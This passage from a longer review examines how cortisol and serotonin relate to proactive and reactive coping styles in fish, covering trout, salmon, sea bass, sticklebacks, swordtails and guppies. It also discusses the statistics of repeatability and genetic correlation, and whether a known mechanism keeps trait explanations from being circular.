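Cortisol also appears to affect memory. Moreira and colleagues found that HR trout lost a learned stress response sooner than LR trout. Barreto, Volpato and Pottinger (2006), in *The effect of elevated blood cortisol levels*, tested whether cortisol alone could speed this loss in unselected fish. They gave some trout slow-release cortisol implants and others implants without cortisol. For ten days they played a jet of water on the surface of each trout's tank and then confined the fish for 30 minutes. They then tested the fish with the jet alone for up to 35 days. On the day after training, the jet raised cortisol in both groups,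 but from the fifth day it did so only in the fish without cortisol implants.

Barreto's doctoral thesis, *Efeitos de estressores e do cortisol na memória em peixes* (2006), describes how he chose the dose. One millilitre of coconut oil with 16 mg of cortisol, about 31 mg per kilogram for trout of this size, kept blood cortisol above normal for 29 days. Mixtures of 30 to 120 mg per millilitre caused disease and many deaths. Stopping the water supply, which had worked as a signal with Moreira's groups, did not work with trout kept alone. Barreto suggests that the grouped trout had responded to the break-up of their shoal when the current stopped. If that is right, part of the difference in memory between the HR and LR lines may reflect how they respond to other fish.

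Like Moreira's experiment, this one used a rise in cortisol as the measure of memory, so negative feedback from the implants could have hidden a response the fish still remembered. Barreto checked this in a separate trial and found that implanted fish still released more cortisol under real confinement in most tests. Implanted fish in the main experiment also responded to the jet on the first day. But a learned signal may be a weaker trigger than real confinement, so a measure other than cortisol, such as movement, would give a clearer answer.

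The implants match the HR line in only one respect. HR trout release more cortisol only under stress, whereas implanted trout have high cortisol day and night for weeks. They are therefore more like trout under constant stress than trout that respond strongly to occasional stress. Giving unselected trout a short dose of cortisol with each stressful event would imitate the HR line more closely.

### Tryptophan diets and serotonin drugs

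Winberg, Øverli and Lepage (2001), in *Suppression of aggression in rainbow trout (Oncorhynchus mykiss) by dietary L-tryptophan*, used diet to change serotonin in young trout. They kept each fish alone for a week, then put a smaller fish into its compartment and recorded the resident's attacks. They then switched some residents to food with 0.15% or 1.5% added tryptophan and repeated the test after three and seven days. These residents attacked less after seven days, but not after three. They ate as much as the controls, so a general loss of appetite or health probably does not explain the change. *Suppression of aggressive behaviour in juvenile Atlantic cod* tests the same treatment and cites a similar fall in cannibalism among young grouper.

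The seven-day diet also lowered cortisol after stress, while three days of it did not, according to Lepage's doctoral thesis, *Dietary L-Tryptophan Suppresses Aggression and Stress Responsiveness in Juvenile Rainbow Trout*. Winberg and colleagues had found no significant effect on cortisol, but the results are compatible if the diet weakens the cortisol response to a stressor without changing the baseline level.

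The tryptophan diet lowered both aggression and cortisol after stress in the same trout. This does not fit the coping-style model well, because low aggression is a reactive trait and low cortisol after stress is a proactive one. More serotonin therefore does not simply move a trout from the proactive to the reactive end of the scale. The drop in cortisol is also the opposite of what observational studies would suggest. *Time course of the effect of dietary L-tryptophan* cites several studies in which fish with higher serotonin turnover had more cortisol, which might suggest that serotonin stimulates the HPI axis. However, stress could produce that correlation by raising both.

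A diet rich in tryptophan might also calm trout through melatonin, a hormone that signals darkness, because cells make melatonin from serotonin. In *Serotonin, but not melatonin, plays a role in shaping dominant–subordinate relationships* (2005), Winberg, Lepage and colleagues examined this possibility in work that included citalopram, a drug that blocks the serotonin transporter. They concluded that serotonin was responsible for the effect.

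Short drug treatments have weaker effects on aggression. Backström and Winberg describe an experiment in which zebrafish spent two hours in water containing 0.5 or 1.5 mg of fluoxetine per litre. Both doses lowered 5-HIAA in the brain, so the drug was reaching its target. Fish on the lower dose spent more time in the centre of an open arena, usually a sign of less anxiety, but neither dose changed aggression. Fluoxetine did reduce aggression in male bluehead wrasse, a reef fish. Backström and Winberg conclude that lasting serotonin activity probably inhibits behaviour through slow changes in the brain rather than directly through the extra serotonin.

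Drugs that act on one type of serotonin receptor also give mixed results. The compound 8-OH-DPAT, which activates the 5-HT1A receptor, increases the release of stress hormones in undisturbed trout, but a low dose reduces it in trout already under stress. Buspirone, a human anxiety drug that acts on the same receptor, affected cortisol in young Atlantic salmon but had no significant effect on movement or aggression, according to *Behavioral and neurophysiological effects of buspirone* (2024). Acting on one part of the serotonin system can evidently change the hormone response without changing behaviour, which is consistent with the two-tier model.

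CRF, the hormone that starts the stress response, also affects serotonin and behaviour. Carpenter and colleagues injected it into the brains of trout and watched them fight for 15 minutes. The treated fish attacked less but retreated even less, and they tended to become dominant. Backström and colleagues let similar pairs fight for an hour, and the treated fish tended to lose. The two teams also defined dominance differently, so the length of the fight may not be the only reason their results differ.

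### Brain chemistry in proactive and reactive fish

If serotonin explains coping styles, it should differ consistently between proactive and reactive fish. So far, the results have been inconsistent about the direction of the difference.

| Fish | Part of the brain | Higher serotonin activity |
|---|---|---|
| HR and LR trout, first study | Brain stem | LR, both before and after stress |
| HR and LR trout, first study | Telencephalon | LR, but only before stress |
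| HR and LR trout, second study | Brain stem and telencephalon | LR, after one and three hours of confinement |
| HR and LR trout, third study | Brain stem | Neither, after 30 and 180 minutes of confinement |
| Salmon that left the nest early or late | Hindbrain | Late |
| Proactive and reactive salmon | Counterpart of the amygdala | Proactive, after stress |
| Sea bass in three groups | Telencephalon | Both extremes, but only in controls |

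The first five rows come from studies that Backström and Winberg review. In the trout lines, most of the evidence suggests that LR fish have higher serotonin turnover. LR fish usually win fights, even though high turnover is typical of the loser in a settled pair and tryptophan makes trout less aggressive. Late-emerging salmon, which behave more like reactive fish, also had higher turnover, so the coping style associated with more serotonin activity differs between the two species.

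Another analysis of the trout lines seems to give the reverse result. Øverli, Pottinger and Winberg, in *Effects of Selection for Stress Responsiveness on Behaviour and Brain Monoamines*, found that stress raised serotonin and dopamine in the brain stem of HR trout and noradrenaline in other regions, but raised none of them in LR trout. The breakdown products also rose only in HR fish. These results can still fit with higher turnover in LR trout, because turnover is the ratio of breakdown product to transmitter. If serotonin and its breakdown product 5-HIAA both rise by half, the ratio doesn't change. A researcher may therefore call the HR line more responsive when reporting only amounts, but call the LR line more active when reporting only turnover.

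In *How do individuals cope with stress*, Vindas, Gorissen and colleagues (2017) looked at smaller brain regions in Atlantic salmon that earlier tests had classed as proactive or reactive. After stress, proactive salmon had more serotonin activity and a more active gene for the 5-HT1A receptor in a region that researchers compare to the mammalian amygdala. Reactive salmon had more cortisol after stress. Before stress, they had more dopamine activity and a more active gene that marks dividing cells in a region comparable to the hippocampus.

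That last result is surprising because defeated trout have high cortisol and fewer new brain cells, and one might expect reactive fish to resemble them. Brain chemistry seems to differ between fish that are reactive by disposition and fish that have become passive through defeat. But the gene measurement and the cell counts come from different species and methods, so the contrast needs a direct test.

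Ferrari and colleagues divided their sea bass into three groups, whereas most studies use two. They gave the low-oxygen escape test to 60 fish at a time and classed the first 20 to leave as proactive, roughly the next 20 as intermediate and those that stayed as reactive. About four months later, they measured brain chemistry in ten fish from each group, with and without half an hour of confinement. In unconfined fish, turnover averaged 0.21 in the proactive group, 0.13 in the intermediate group and 0.18 in the reactive group. In confined fish, it averaged between 0.32 and 0.35 in all three groups.

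Turnover was higher in both extreme groups than in the intermediate group, so a fish's turnover did not indicate which extreme it belonged to. If the team had compared only the two extremes, they would have found no difference. Intermediate fish were also the heaviest on average, and Ferrari and colleagues suggest that they were the best adapted to the rearing conditions. If so, resting turnover may reflect how well a fish copes with its tank more than its coping style.

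The control fish were not truly at rest. The researchers had netted, lightly anaesthetised and sorted them before taking blood, and their cortisol was no lower than that of confined fish. Every group in the study averaged above 560 ng/ml, which Ferrari and colleagues attributed to handling and the species' strong stress response. But turnover was clearly lower in the controls, so their serotonin cells may have been slower to respond. The difference between the groups may therefore reflect how their brains respond to the first minutes of handling rather than their undisturbed state. Across all the fish measured, turnover and cortisol correlated at 0.34, so one accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other.

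### From an effect to a lasting difference

Correlation alone cannot show whether cortisol makes a trout lose or losing raises its cortisol. In the implant experiments, the experimenter chose which fish got the hormone before any fight, so the results show that cortisol can lower a trout's rank. Natural differences in cortisol still may not be the reason some trout usually win and others usually lose. Similarly, starving a trout can make it take more risks, but bold trout in a well-fed tank are not necessarily hungry.

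A chemical can explain a lasting difference in behaviour between coping styles only if its level differs enough to affect behaviour between undisturbed or naturally stressed fish of each style, and if that difference lasts as long as the behaviour does. Implants that keep cortisol high all day do not reproduce a natural difference between the HR and LR lines. Most treatments also lasted between a few hours and a few weeks, and researchers seldom retested the fish after the treatment wore off.

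One experiment did look for effects that outlasted the hormone. *Stress axis programming generates long-term effects on cognitive abilities* describes fish of a cooperatively breeding species, *Neolamprologus pulcher*, that received cortisol early in life. A year and a half later, they learned a colour task as well as the controls but did worse when the rule was reversed. Earlier work had found that the same treatment made these fish more aggressive in contests, and that their contests lasted longer, but they did not win more often. Early exposure to cortisol can therefore cause lasting differences between individuals. These effects are the opposite of what the coping-style scale predicts, since it associates high cortisol with flexible, unaggressive fish.

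DiBattista and colleagues gave RU486 only to fish that also had extra cortisol, so their experiment does not show what happens when the drug blocks a trout's own hormone. A more direct test would remove the effect of the natural difference in cortisol by giving RU486 alone to HR and LR trout before they meet. If the HR fish then won about half the contests, their stronger cortisol response would be a likely cause of their usual defeats. If they kept losing, the cause would probably be something else, such as brain differences that selection or chance produced along with the difference in cortisol.

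## Coping styles in fish not bred for them

Selective breeding and hormone implants both produce fish that are unusual for their species. To learn how cortisol and behaviour are related in an ordinary population, researchers have to measure both in unselected fish, ideally several times in each one. Many of these studies began as a search for a quick test that fish farmers could use to pick out the animals that cope best with captivity.

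### Screening tests on farms

Ibarra-Zatarain, Fatsini and colleagues (2016), in *Characterization of stress coping style in Senegalese sole*, cite evidence that proactive fish tend to grow faster, resist disease better and reproduce more successfully. If so, a farm could benefit from breeding them. Breeding is a particular problem in Senegalese sole, a flatfish farmed in Spain, France and Portugal, because males born in captivity do not court females. Most tests of coping style need special tanks and hours of observation, so the researchers looked for tests that a farm worker could run during routine handling.

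The researchers tested 61 juveniles and 59 adult breeders. They held each fish in a net for 90 seconds under water and 90 seconds in the air, timing its movements and counting its attempts to escape. Each fish then spent five minutes in an unfamiliar tank and another five in a much smaller one. The researchers also timed how long each fish took to right itself after being turned upside down, and how long breeders took to succumb to an anaesthetic. They took blood about 35 to 40 minutes after the last test.

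Three of the tests (the net, the new tank and the small tank) gave the clearest results. They separated the fish along two dimensions, which the researchers called "fearfulness-reactivity" and "activity-exploration". The researchers considered these dimensions representative of the physiological side of coping style as well. But they took blood samples after the whole series of tests, so the cortisol levels reflected the combined effects of netting, air exposure, confinement and anaesthesia.

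The evidence that the sole behaved consistently is also limited. The researchers compared juveniles with breeders, but similar results in two groups do not show that any one fish would behave the same way again. A month after the first tests, they did retest the same individuals, which could swim through a small opening from a dark, sandy area into a brighter, bare one. They then compared the earlier scores of the fish that crossed with those of the fish that stayed. They took no more blood samples, so they could test whether behaviour was consistent over time but not whether cortisol levels were.

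Researchers have developed similar tests for other farmed species. The net test for sole came partly from work on gilthead sea bream, and the low-oxygen test has often been used for sea bass. Ferrari and colleagues sorted sea bass this way, but cortisol was so high in every group, even without confinement, that a difference between coping styles would have been hard to see. For Nile tilapia, Gesto, Skov and Jokumsen (2017), in *Emergence Time and Skin Melanin Spot Patterns Do Not Correlate with Growth*, cite one study in which a fish's preferred water temperature predicted its personality, and another in which feeding behaviour and the stress response explained how efficiently a fish turned food into growth. They note that for most behavioural screening methods it is still unclear whether a fish would get the same result twice.

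### Nest emergence and skin spots in trout

Gesto and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using two features that do not depend on how a fish behaves on a given day. The first was emergence time, when a larva leaves the gravel nest and starts to look for food. In wild salmon and trout, larvae that leave early tend to be bolder and more aggressive. The second was the number of dark spots on the skin. Kittilsen and colleagues had found more spots on salmon with a weak stress response and on trout from the low-responding (LR) line. Cortisol might explain the link, because it may stimulate a skin protein that blocks dark pigment production.

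Researchers bought 15,000 trout eggs from a hatchery and let the larvae develop in artificial nests made of golf balls. A surface current carried each larva away as it swam up. Emergence lasted nine days, and the researchers kept the first, middle and last 20% of larvae to leave.

Ten months later, the researchers put 45 fish from each group into shared tanks and weighed them after 15 days of normal feeding, ten days of fasting and seven days on short rations. The three groups grew at similar rates and lost weight at similar rates during the fast. If early emergers were proactive, they should have lost more weight, because proactive fish usually use more energy at rest. With 45 fish per group, the study would usually have detected a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations between two groups.

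In a second experiment, six large tanks each held 15 trout that received very little food, which lets one or two fish take control of the feeding spot. One to three fish did so in each tank. The 20 fish that grew most and the 20 that grew least came from all three emergence groups in similar proportions (p = 0.37). In a third experiment, the researchers chased groups of trout with a net for two minutes. Cortisol and serotonin turnover rose within an hour and fell again by four hours, with no differences between the emergence groups.

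Spot number did not predict growth, success in competition or cortisol in any of the experiments. The cortisol comparison was the weakest because it used only about 50 fish at each time point, which would miss a true correlation of 0.26 about half the time. Gesto and colleagues also suggest that a group chase may be a poor way to measure cortisol, because it is harder to know each fish's level beforehand than when fish are confined individually. The studies that did find a link between cortisol and spots used individual confinement.

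The results have two possible explanations. The hatchery had bred its trout selectively for more than 20 generations, and a link between emergence time and coping style that exists in wild fish may have disappeared during domestication. A similar study of farmed Atlantic salmon also found no link. Alternatively, the link may be weak everywhere, and a few early studies may have overestimated it. Either way, the practical advice for farms is not to choose breeding trout by their spots or emergence time.

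### Why one cortisol sample is not enough

Each sole and trout was blood-sampled once after a stressor. One sample per fish gives only the sum of lasting variation (V_I) and day-to-day variation (V_R), so the data are compatible with any split between them.

The problem also affects correlations between cortisol and behaviour. When each fish is measured once, the observed correlation mixes two quite different relationships:

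r_P = r_I × √(R_B × R_C) + r_W × √((1 − R_B) × (1 − R_C))

R_B and R_C are the repeatabilities of the behaviour and of cortisol. r_I is the correlation across individuals between their true average behaviour and true average cortisol, and it is the correlation that coping-style theory is about. r_W is the correlation within individuals, between day-to-day changes in a fish's behaviour and in its cortisol.

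Suppose boldness has a repeatability of 0.30 and cortisol 0.15, and that naturally bold fish release much less cortisol than shy fish (r_I = −0.8). Suppose also that each fish is a little bolder on days when its cortisol is high (r_W = 0.3). The first term is −0.8 × 0.21 = −0.17, the second is 0.3 × 0.77 = 0.23, and the observed correlation is 0.06. A researcher who tested a thousand fish once each would conclude that boldness and cortisol are unrelated, even though the lasting differences between the fish closely fit the theory. With other values, the observed correlation could suggest a coping style where none exists.

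Houslay, Earley and colleagues (2019), in *Habituation and individual variation in the endocrine stress response*, measured the cortisol that 32 guppies released during an hour in beakers of clean water, with handling and confinement as the stressor. They tested each fish four times, two days apart. The repeatability of cortisol release was 0.15, with a standard error of 0.10. Correlations between pairs of samples ranged from −0.24 to 0.35, so a fish's rank on one day poorly predicted its rank on another.

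At that repeatability, averaging four samples per fish would give a measure in which only about 41% of the variance came from lasting differences between fish. Reaching 80% would take about 23 samples. The guppies also released roughly 46% less cortisol the second time than the first, which suggests that they got used to the procedure. Repeated sampling therefore makes the measure more reliable, but a fish's later samples measure its response to a familiar stressor.

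### Sticklebacks and a robotic heron

*Personality, plasticity, and predation* (Fürtbauer, Pond and colleagues, 2015) shows how different the two kinds of correlation can be in wild-caught sticklebacks. The researchers tested 20 females once a week for five weeks, after collecting hormone from each fish on five consecutive days to get it used to the sampling. On a test day, each fish spent an hour in a small beaker, then 20 minutes in a tank with a plastic plant for cover. A robotic arm hidden behind a curtain then struck with a clay heron's head, and the researchers filmed the fish for another 20 minutes before collecting hormone again.

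After the strike, the sticklebacks were shyer and less active, and they had more cortisol. Some consistently had more cortisol after the strike than others, but they were not consistently shyer or less active. However, an individual stickleback was shyer on days when it had released more cortisol before the test.

If the team had tested each stickleback on only one day, this link between cortisol and shyness could have looked like a coping style, with shy, reactive fish releasing more cortisol. The repeated tests show that it came at least partly from day-to-day changes within each fish. The data don't show whether cortisol made the fish shy, because a rough capture on the morning of a test could have both raised cortisol and made the fish wary.

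The absence of a link between cortisol and behaviour across individuals is less conclusive. The researchers combined six measures into two scores, activity and shyness. Activity had a repeatability of 0.26 before the strike and 0.36 after it, but shyness had only 0.08 and 0.11, neither significant. If individual sticklebacks hardly differ in average shyness, there is little lasting variation for cortisol to correlate with. A sample of 20 fish is also too small to detect a modest correlation. The result for activity is somewhat stronger evidence against a coping style.

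Fürtbauer and colleagues also point out that patterns between populations need not hold within them. Panamanian bishops, small freshwater fish, are more active and release less cortisol under stress where predators are common, which looks like a proactive style. Guppies from more dangerous streams likewise have less resting cortisol. But predators could change a population's behaviour and hormones separately, through natural selection or experience. Bold individuals would then not necessarily have less cortisol than shy ones in the same stream, and studies within populations have often found no such relationship.

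### Swordtails tested five times

Boulton and colleagues designed their study of the swordtail *Xiphophorus birchmanni* to separate lasting differences from daily ones. They kept 20 males singly, because male swordtails form hierarchies and bullying could have affected both hormones and behaviour. Between the two beaker periods of each of the five trials, they put a male in a brightly lit tank with one sheltered corner. After five minutes, they filmed it for two minutes. A plastic heron then swung down at about 4.5 metres per second and stopped with a bang at the water's surface, and they kept filming for two more minutes.

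Boulton and colleagues took five measures from the film before the strike: distance swum, time spent active, area covered, time in the middle of the tank and time outside the shelter. They then tested how far individual differences in these measures could be reduced to a single scale. One axis, which they interpret as running from shy to bold, accounted for 96.2% of the variance between individuals. A male that usually swam further than others also usually covered more ground, ventured into the middle more and spent less time in the shelter.

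The figure of 96.2% refers only to variation between fish. Repeatability ranged from 0.10 for time in the middle to 0.31 for activity, so most of the variation in every measure came from the same fish behaving differently on different days. Averaged over the five measures, the axis accounts for about 22% of all the variation. The measures also overlap, because all five record the same two minutes of swimming. A fish that moves more will almost inevitably cover more ground, and one that stays in the shelter cannot be in the middle. A single strong axis is therefore partly to be expected.

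The results for behaviour after the heron strike were less clear. In all but two trials the fish fled straight to the shelter, and in about two-thirds of trials it stayed there until filming ended. The researchers could therefore record only whether a fish came out, not how long it took. Bolder fish tended to come out more often, but none of the correlations was statistically reliable. Two minutes of filming was probably too short, though a longer wait would have interfered with the hormone sampling.

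The males released an average of 1,871 picograms of cortisol an hour in the first beaker, before the trial, and 669 in the second, after it. Being caught and put in a beaker seems to have been more stressful than the heron attack, or else the cortisol surge from capture had triggered enough negative feedback to suppress a second one. The second sample had a repeatability of 0.04, so it could not be used to tell the males apart.

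The first sample was more consistent, but only for a while. The correlations between trials, four days apart, show how it changed:

| | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 2 | 0.85 | | | |
| Trial 3 | 0.52 | 0.72 | | |
| Trial 4 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.32 | |
| Trial 5 | −0.21 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.02 |

If Boulton and colleagues had stopped after two trials, cortisol would have looked like a highly stable trait. Its repeatability was 0.32 and statistically significant over the first three trials, but it was not significant over all five. A fish's cortisol in the first trial did not usefully predict its cortisol 16 days later. They cite a 2009 meta-analysis by Bell and colleagues to support the expectation that repeatability generally falls as the time between measurements grows. The males may also have got used to the beaker at different rates, which would have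 changed their ranking. Two measurements a few days apart are better than one, but they can still make a temporary difference look lasting.

Boulton and colleagues predicted that bolder males would release less cortisol and more 11-ketotestosterone, the main male sex hormone in many fish. Instead, the more active males tended to release more of both. The estimated correlation between a male's usual activity and his usual cortisol was strong and positive, but very uncertain because the study had only 20 fish. Adding links between individuals' activity and hormones did not significantly improve the statistical model (p = 0.07). The study does not support the predicted negative link between boldness and cortisol, and it provides only weak evidence for a positive one.

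### A pedigree of guppies

Houslay, Earley and colleagues (2022) ran a larger study, *Genetic integration of behavioural and endocrine components of the stress response*, which could estimate these correlations more precisely and test whether they are inherited. They tested 1,384 guppies descended from wild fish caught in Trinidad in 2008, running 5,966 behavioural trials over several generations and measuring cortisol in 629 of the fish.

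The researchers knew who most of the parents were because they had paired each male with several females and recorded the broods. Full siblings share half of their genes on average, and half-siblings a quarter. If relatives resemble each other in proportion to the genes they share, a statistical model can use the resemblance to estimate how much of the variation is genetic. Young guppies spent their first weeks in tanks with their full siblings, which could also make siblings alike. But families with the same father and different mothers grew up in separate tanks, so a shared tank is less likely to explain the resemblance between half-siblings. The researchers also mixed adults from different families in the same tanks before testing.

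At least two weeks after the behavioural tests, each guppy in the hormone study spent an hour in a beaker on three occasions, two days apart. The researchers measured cortisol in the samples from the first and third occasions. Its heritability was 0.31, below most of the estimates for trout, and its repeatability was 0.37, so genes accounted for more than 80% of the lasting differences between fish. The earlier repeatability estimate of 0.15 came from 32 guppies and is far less reliable.

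The heritability of the guppies' cortisol response was 0.29 for the first confinement and 0.13 for the third. The fish released less cortisol the third time, and those with the strongest inherited response showed the largest drop, so the differences between fish shrank. Their ranking stayed much the same. A breeder who wanted to change the cortisol response would therefore make faster progress by testing fish that had never been confined in a beaker.

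In the behavioural tests, some guppies covered long distances by racing back and forth along the tank walls, which looks more like an attempt to escape than bold exploration. Most researchers would class these fish as bold because they swam a long way in an open tank. To separate exploration from escape, the team simulated 500 random swims of different lengths and recorded how much of the tank each one covered. They then compared every real fish with a random swimmer that had travelled the same distance. A fish that covered more of the tank than the random swimmer was exploring, and one that covered less was probably fleeing.

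### The genetic covariance matrix

Houslay and colleagues wanted to know whether the same genes influence cortisol and behaviour. They estimated a genetic covariance matrix, a table with one row and one column for each trait. The diagonal cells hold each trait's additive genetic variance, and the other cells hold the genetic covariance of each pair of traits. A covariance is positive if the genetic effects that raise one trait tend to raise the other, and negative if they tend to lower it. For six traits, the matrix contains six variances and 15 different covariances.

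Guppies that inherit a tendency to stay in the middle of the tank also tend to inherit a weaker cortisol response. The genetic correlation between time spent in the middle and cortisol is about −0.62, which is the covariance (−0.082) divided by the square root of the product of the two variances (0.145 and 0.121).

A matrix of 21 numbers is hard to interpret, so researchers look for its main axis. With only two traits, each fish could be plotted as a point on a graph according to the values it had inherited. The points would form a round cloud if the traits were inherited independently and a long oval if they were inherited together. The main axis would be the line along the length of the oval.

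If two traits each have a genetic variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.6, the variance is 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 along the length of the oval and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 across it. The main axis therefore holds 1.6 of the total of 2, or 80%, compared with half if the covariance were zero. The same calculation works with six traits. If they were independent and had equal variances, each axis would hold about 17% of the genetic variance.

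In the guppies, the main axis accounted for 59.5% of the genetic variance (95% interval 47.5% to 75.7%), and the next largest accounted for 20.2%. This is strong evidence that the traits are partly inherited together. But genetic variance was only about 13% of the total variance in the six measures, so the main axis accounts for around 8% of the total. Four of the traits were also measured from the same film of each fish, which makes a single large axis more likely, as it did in the swordtails. The position of cortisol on the axis is more informative, because cortisol was measured after a different stressor on a different day.

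### Cortisol at the flight end

At one end of the main axis were guppies that swam far, kept close to the walls, covered little ground for the distance they travelled and rarely stopped. Houslay and colleagues describe this as a "flight" type of response. These fish also had higher cortisol. At the other end were guppies that stopped more often, explored more, spent more time in the middle and had lower cortisol. The link with cortisol was clearer for some behaviours than for others:

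| Behaviour | Genetic correlation with cortisol | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the middle of the tank | −0.62 | −1.14 to −0.16 |
| Number of freezes | −0.56 | −1.07 to −0.07 |
| Ground covered for the distance swum | −0.38 | −0.96 to 0.27 |
| Distance swum | 0.43 | −0.03 to 0.97 |
| Speed of leaving a shelter | −0.02 | −0.81 to 0.79 |

(Some intervals extend past −1, which no true correlation can do, because the researchers calculated them from simulated estimates.)

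The last row of the table shows emergence time, a common measure of boldness. The researchers put a guppy in a dark compartment, opened a door after 30 seconds, and timed how soon it came out into a brightly lit tank. Emergence time was slightly heritable (0.09) but did not load on the main axis, so a fish's position on that axis did little to predict how soon it would leave the shelter. Houslay and colleagues suggest that boldness and coping style may be different things in guppies, or that some guppies feel less safe in the shelter than in the open. In an earlier experiment, some guppies had used a shelter less after a simulated attack. However, the interval in the table is so wide that the data are compatible with a strong link between emergence time and cortisol in either direction.

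The guppy results also show that a measure of boldness developed in one species may mean little in another. In the swordtails, males that usually swam further also spent more time in the middle of the tank, with a correlation of 0.84 between individuals. In the guppies, the genetic correlation between the same two measures was −0.66. The swordtails' tank had a sheltered corner and the guppies' did not, and a correlation between individuals is not the same as a genetic one. Even so, a high score for distance swum would reflect opposite tendencies in the two species.

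*Testing the stability of behavioural coping style across stress contexts* had already raised doubts about a single scale in this guppy population. It analyses data from 105 guppies, filmed repeatedly before and after either a model heron strike or the sudden sight of a predatory fish in the next tank. Differences between individuals did not fit a simple boldness scale from cautious to risk-taking, but the way their behaviours varied together hardly changed from one threat to another. The guppies therefore meet one requirement of a coping style, which is that behavioural differences last and carry over between dangers.

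It is less clear whether the main axis represents style, with equally stressed guppies fleeing at one end and freezing at the other, or strength, with guppies at the low-cortisol end being calmer. Houslay and colleagues prefer the style interpretation but acknowledge that the distinction is partly subjective. They also doubt that their data can separate the two dimensions of the two-tier model, because that model does not require style and strength to appear on different axes of the matrix.

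The definition of freezing favours the second interpretation. The tracking software counted a freeze whenever a guppy's speed fell below 4 cm per second for at least two and a half seconds, so a relaxed fish drifting slowly through the middle of the tank would count as frozen. Fish with a genetic tendency to freeze more also tended to spend more time in the middle, which a frightened guppy would be expected to avoid. If many of these "freezes" were pauses by calm fish, the low-cortisol end of the axis can be explained without a distinct reactive style.

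### Two opposite predictions

Houslay and colleagues describe the coping-style model as predicting higher glucocorticoid levels in proactive animals than in reactive ones, so they call their results broadly consistent with it. Boulton and colleagues describe the model as predicting lower levels in proactive animals, and therefore treat a similar result in swordtails as evidence against it. Both teams cite the 1999 review by Koolhaas and colleagues, and three researchers, Grimmer, Earley and Wilson, worked on both studies.

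The 1999 review supports Boulton's version. The guppy paper contains the same reversal as the paper by Prentice and colleagues, but here it affects the conclusion. The heritabilities and covariance matrix remain valid because they do not depend on any theory of coping styles. But if flight-type guppies are proactive, their high cortisol is the opposite of what the original model predicts.

Unselected fish and selected lines also disagree about the direction of the link:

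| Fish | Cortisol in the more proactive fish | Source of the cortisol |
|---|---|---|
| HR and LR trout lines | Lower | Blood |
| Zebrafish lines selected for movement | Lower at six minutes | Whole body |
| Swordtails | Higher, but not significantly | Water |
| Guppies | Higher | Water |
| Sticklebacks | No consistent difference | Water |

The 1999 prediction fits the first two rows, and the prediction in the guppy paper fits the third and fourth. If researchers count a result in either direction as support, the model fits four of the five rows, but only because it no longer makes a prediction that could have been wrong.

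The direction of the link between cortisol and coping style is evidence about the model only if the model predicts one direction over the other. As a rough illustration, suppose a study has a 90% chance of finding lower cortisol in proactive fish if the model is true, and that either direction is equally likely if it is false. Finding lower cortisol then favours the model by a factor of 1.8 (0.9/0.5), while finding higher cortisol counts against it by a factor of five (0.5/0.1). If the model allows both directions equally, each has a probability of 0.5 whether or not the model is true, so neither result is evidence for or against it. The two-tier model is even harder to test if researchers can switch to it after seeing the results, because it also accounts for finding no link.

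The direction of the link between activity and cortisol may differ because the studies measured cortisol differently. Both studies that found higher cortisol in active fish measured it in the water, whereas the studies of selected lines measured it in blood or whole bodies. Fish release cortisol mainly through their gills, so an agitated swordtail or guppy that breathes harder in its beaker might release more than a calm one with the same blood level. In the 2019 guppy study, Houslay and colleagues similarly suggested that females might release more free cortisol than males because of differences in their gills.

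This explanation is only a guess. Boulton and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between cortisol in the water and cortisol in whole-body extracts, so water cortisol is a good guide to cortisol in the body. But about a third of the variation in one measure is unexplained by the other, so a fish's activity could still bias the result. The studies also differ in species, stressor and breeding history, and these differences could explain the disagreement too. Taking blood and water samples from the same trout, which are large enough for both, would show whether active fish release more cortisol into the water than their blood levels would suggest.

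Breeding calmer fish by selecting on behaviour, as Houslay and colleagues suggest, depends on whether the behaviour is genetically correlated with higher or lower cortisol. Applied to their estimates, the formula for a correlated response predicts that choosing guppies 1.5 standard deviations above average for time in the middle of the tank would lower cortisol by about 0.21 standard deviations in one generation. Choosing equally extreme fish for distance swum, which researchers also commonly score as boldness, would instead raise cortisol by about 0.15 standard deviations, although that estimate is less certain.

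## Whether a known mechanism makes a trait attribution more credible

Suppose one trout comes out to feed in a strange tank while another stays in a corner, and a biologist explains that the first trout is bold. If "bold" only means that a fish readily does things like feeding in strange tanks, the biologist has just redescribed the behaviour. Any trait attribution, the claim that an individual has a trait such as boldness, risks this circularity. Mechanistic grounding, which is evidence that an identified internal state or structure produces the behaviour a trait name summarises, might help. The main candidate mechanisms in fish involve cortisol and serotonin.

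### The dormitive virtue of opium

The playwright Molière mocked this kind of explanation with the "dormitive virtue" of opium, its supposed power to cause sleep. Kistler's *The Material Mind* sets out the objection behind the joke. Causes and effects are connected as a matter of fact, but a sleep-inducing power is connected to sleep by definition, so it seems that the power cannot cause the sleep.

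Kistler replies that the definition covers only the general case. Fragile things, by definition, tend to break when they fall, but "this vase broke because it was fragile" can still be false. The vase may have landed on a mine that would have shattered a sturdy one too. A fragile vase can also survive a fall if the floor is mounted on springs. Someone who blames the vase's fragility is therefore making the factual claim that the cause lay mainly in the vase.

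"It fed because it is bold" makes a similar claim about the trout. The claim would be false if any trout would have fed in that tank, or if this one had gone without food for longer than usual. Experimenters can check by testing other fish and retesting this one. If the feeding score has a repeatability of 0.30, a trout that scores one standard deviation above average today should score about 0.3 standard deviations above average on another day. The attribution therefore has some predictive value, but not much, and it can still misidentify the cause. For example, a trout may hide in every test because it lives with an aggressive tankmate.

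Knowing the mechanism behind boldness could let researchers measure the trait without relying on behaviour, predict new behaviour, intervene, and give a reason for grouping some behaviours together and leaving others out. Researchers can already do the equivalent with morphine, the main sleep-inducing compound in opium. They can measure the morphine in a sample before anyone takes it, predict that an injection of pure morphine will also make a patient drowsy, block the receptors it acts on to see whether the drowsiness goes away, and explain why drowsiness comes with pain relief and slow breathing.

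### What cortisol and serotonin add in fish

Researchers can measure cortisol without observing a fish's behavior. Pottinger and Carrick chose their parent trout by cortisol alone, and the LR fish still won most contests. Because the contests could have turned out otherwise, explaining the fish's behavior by their cortisol is not merely circular.

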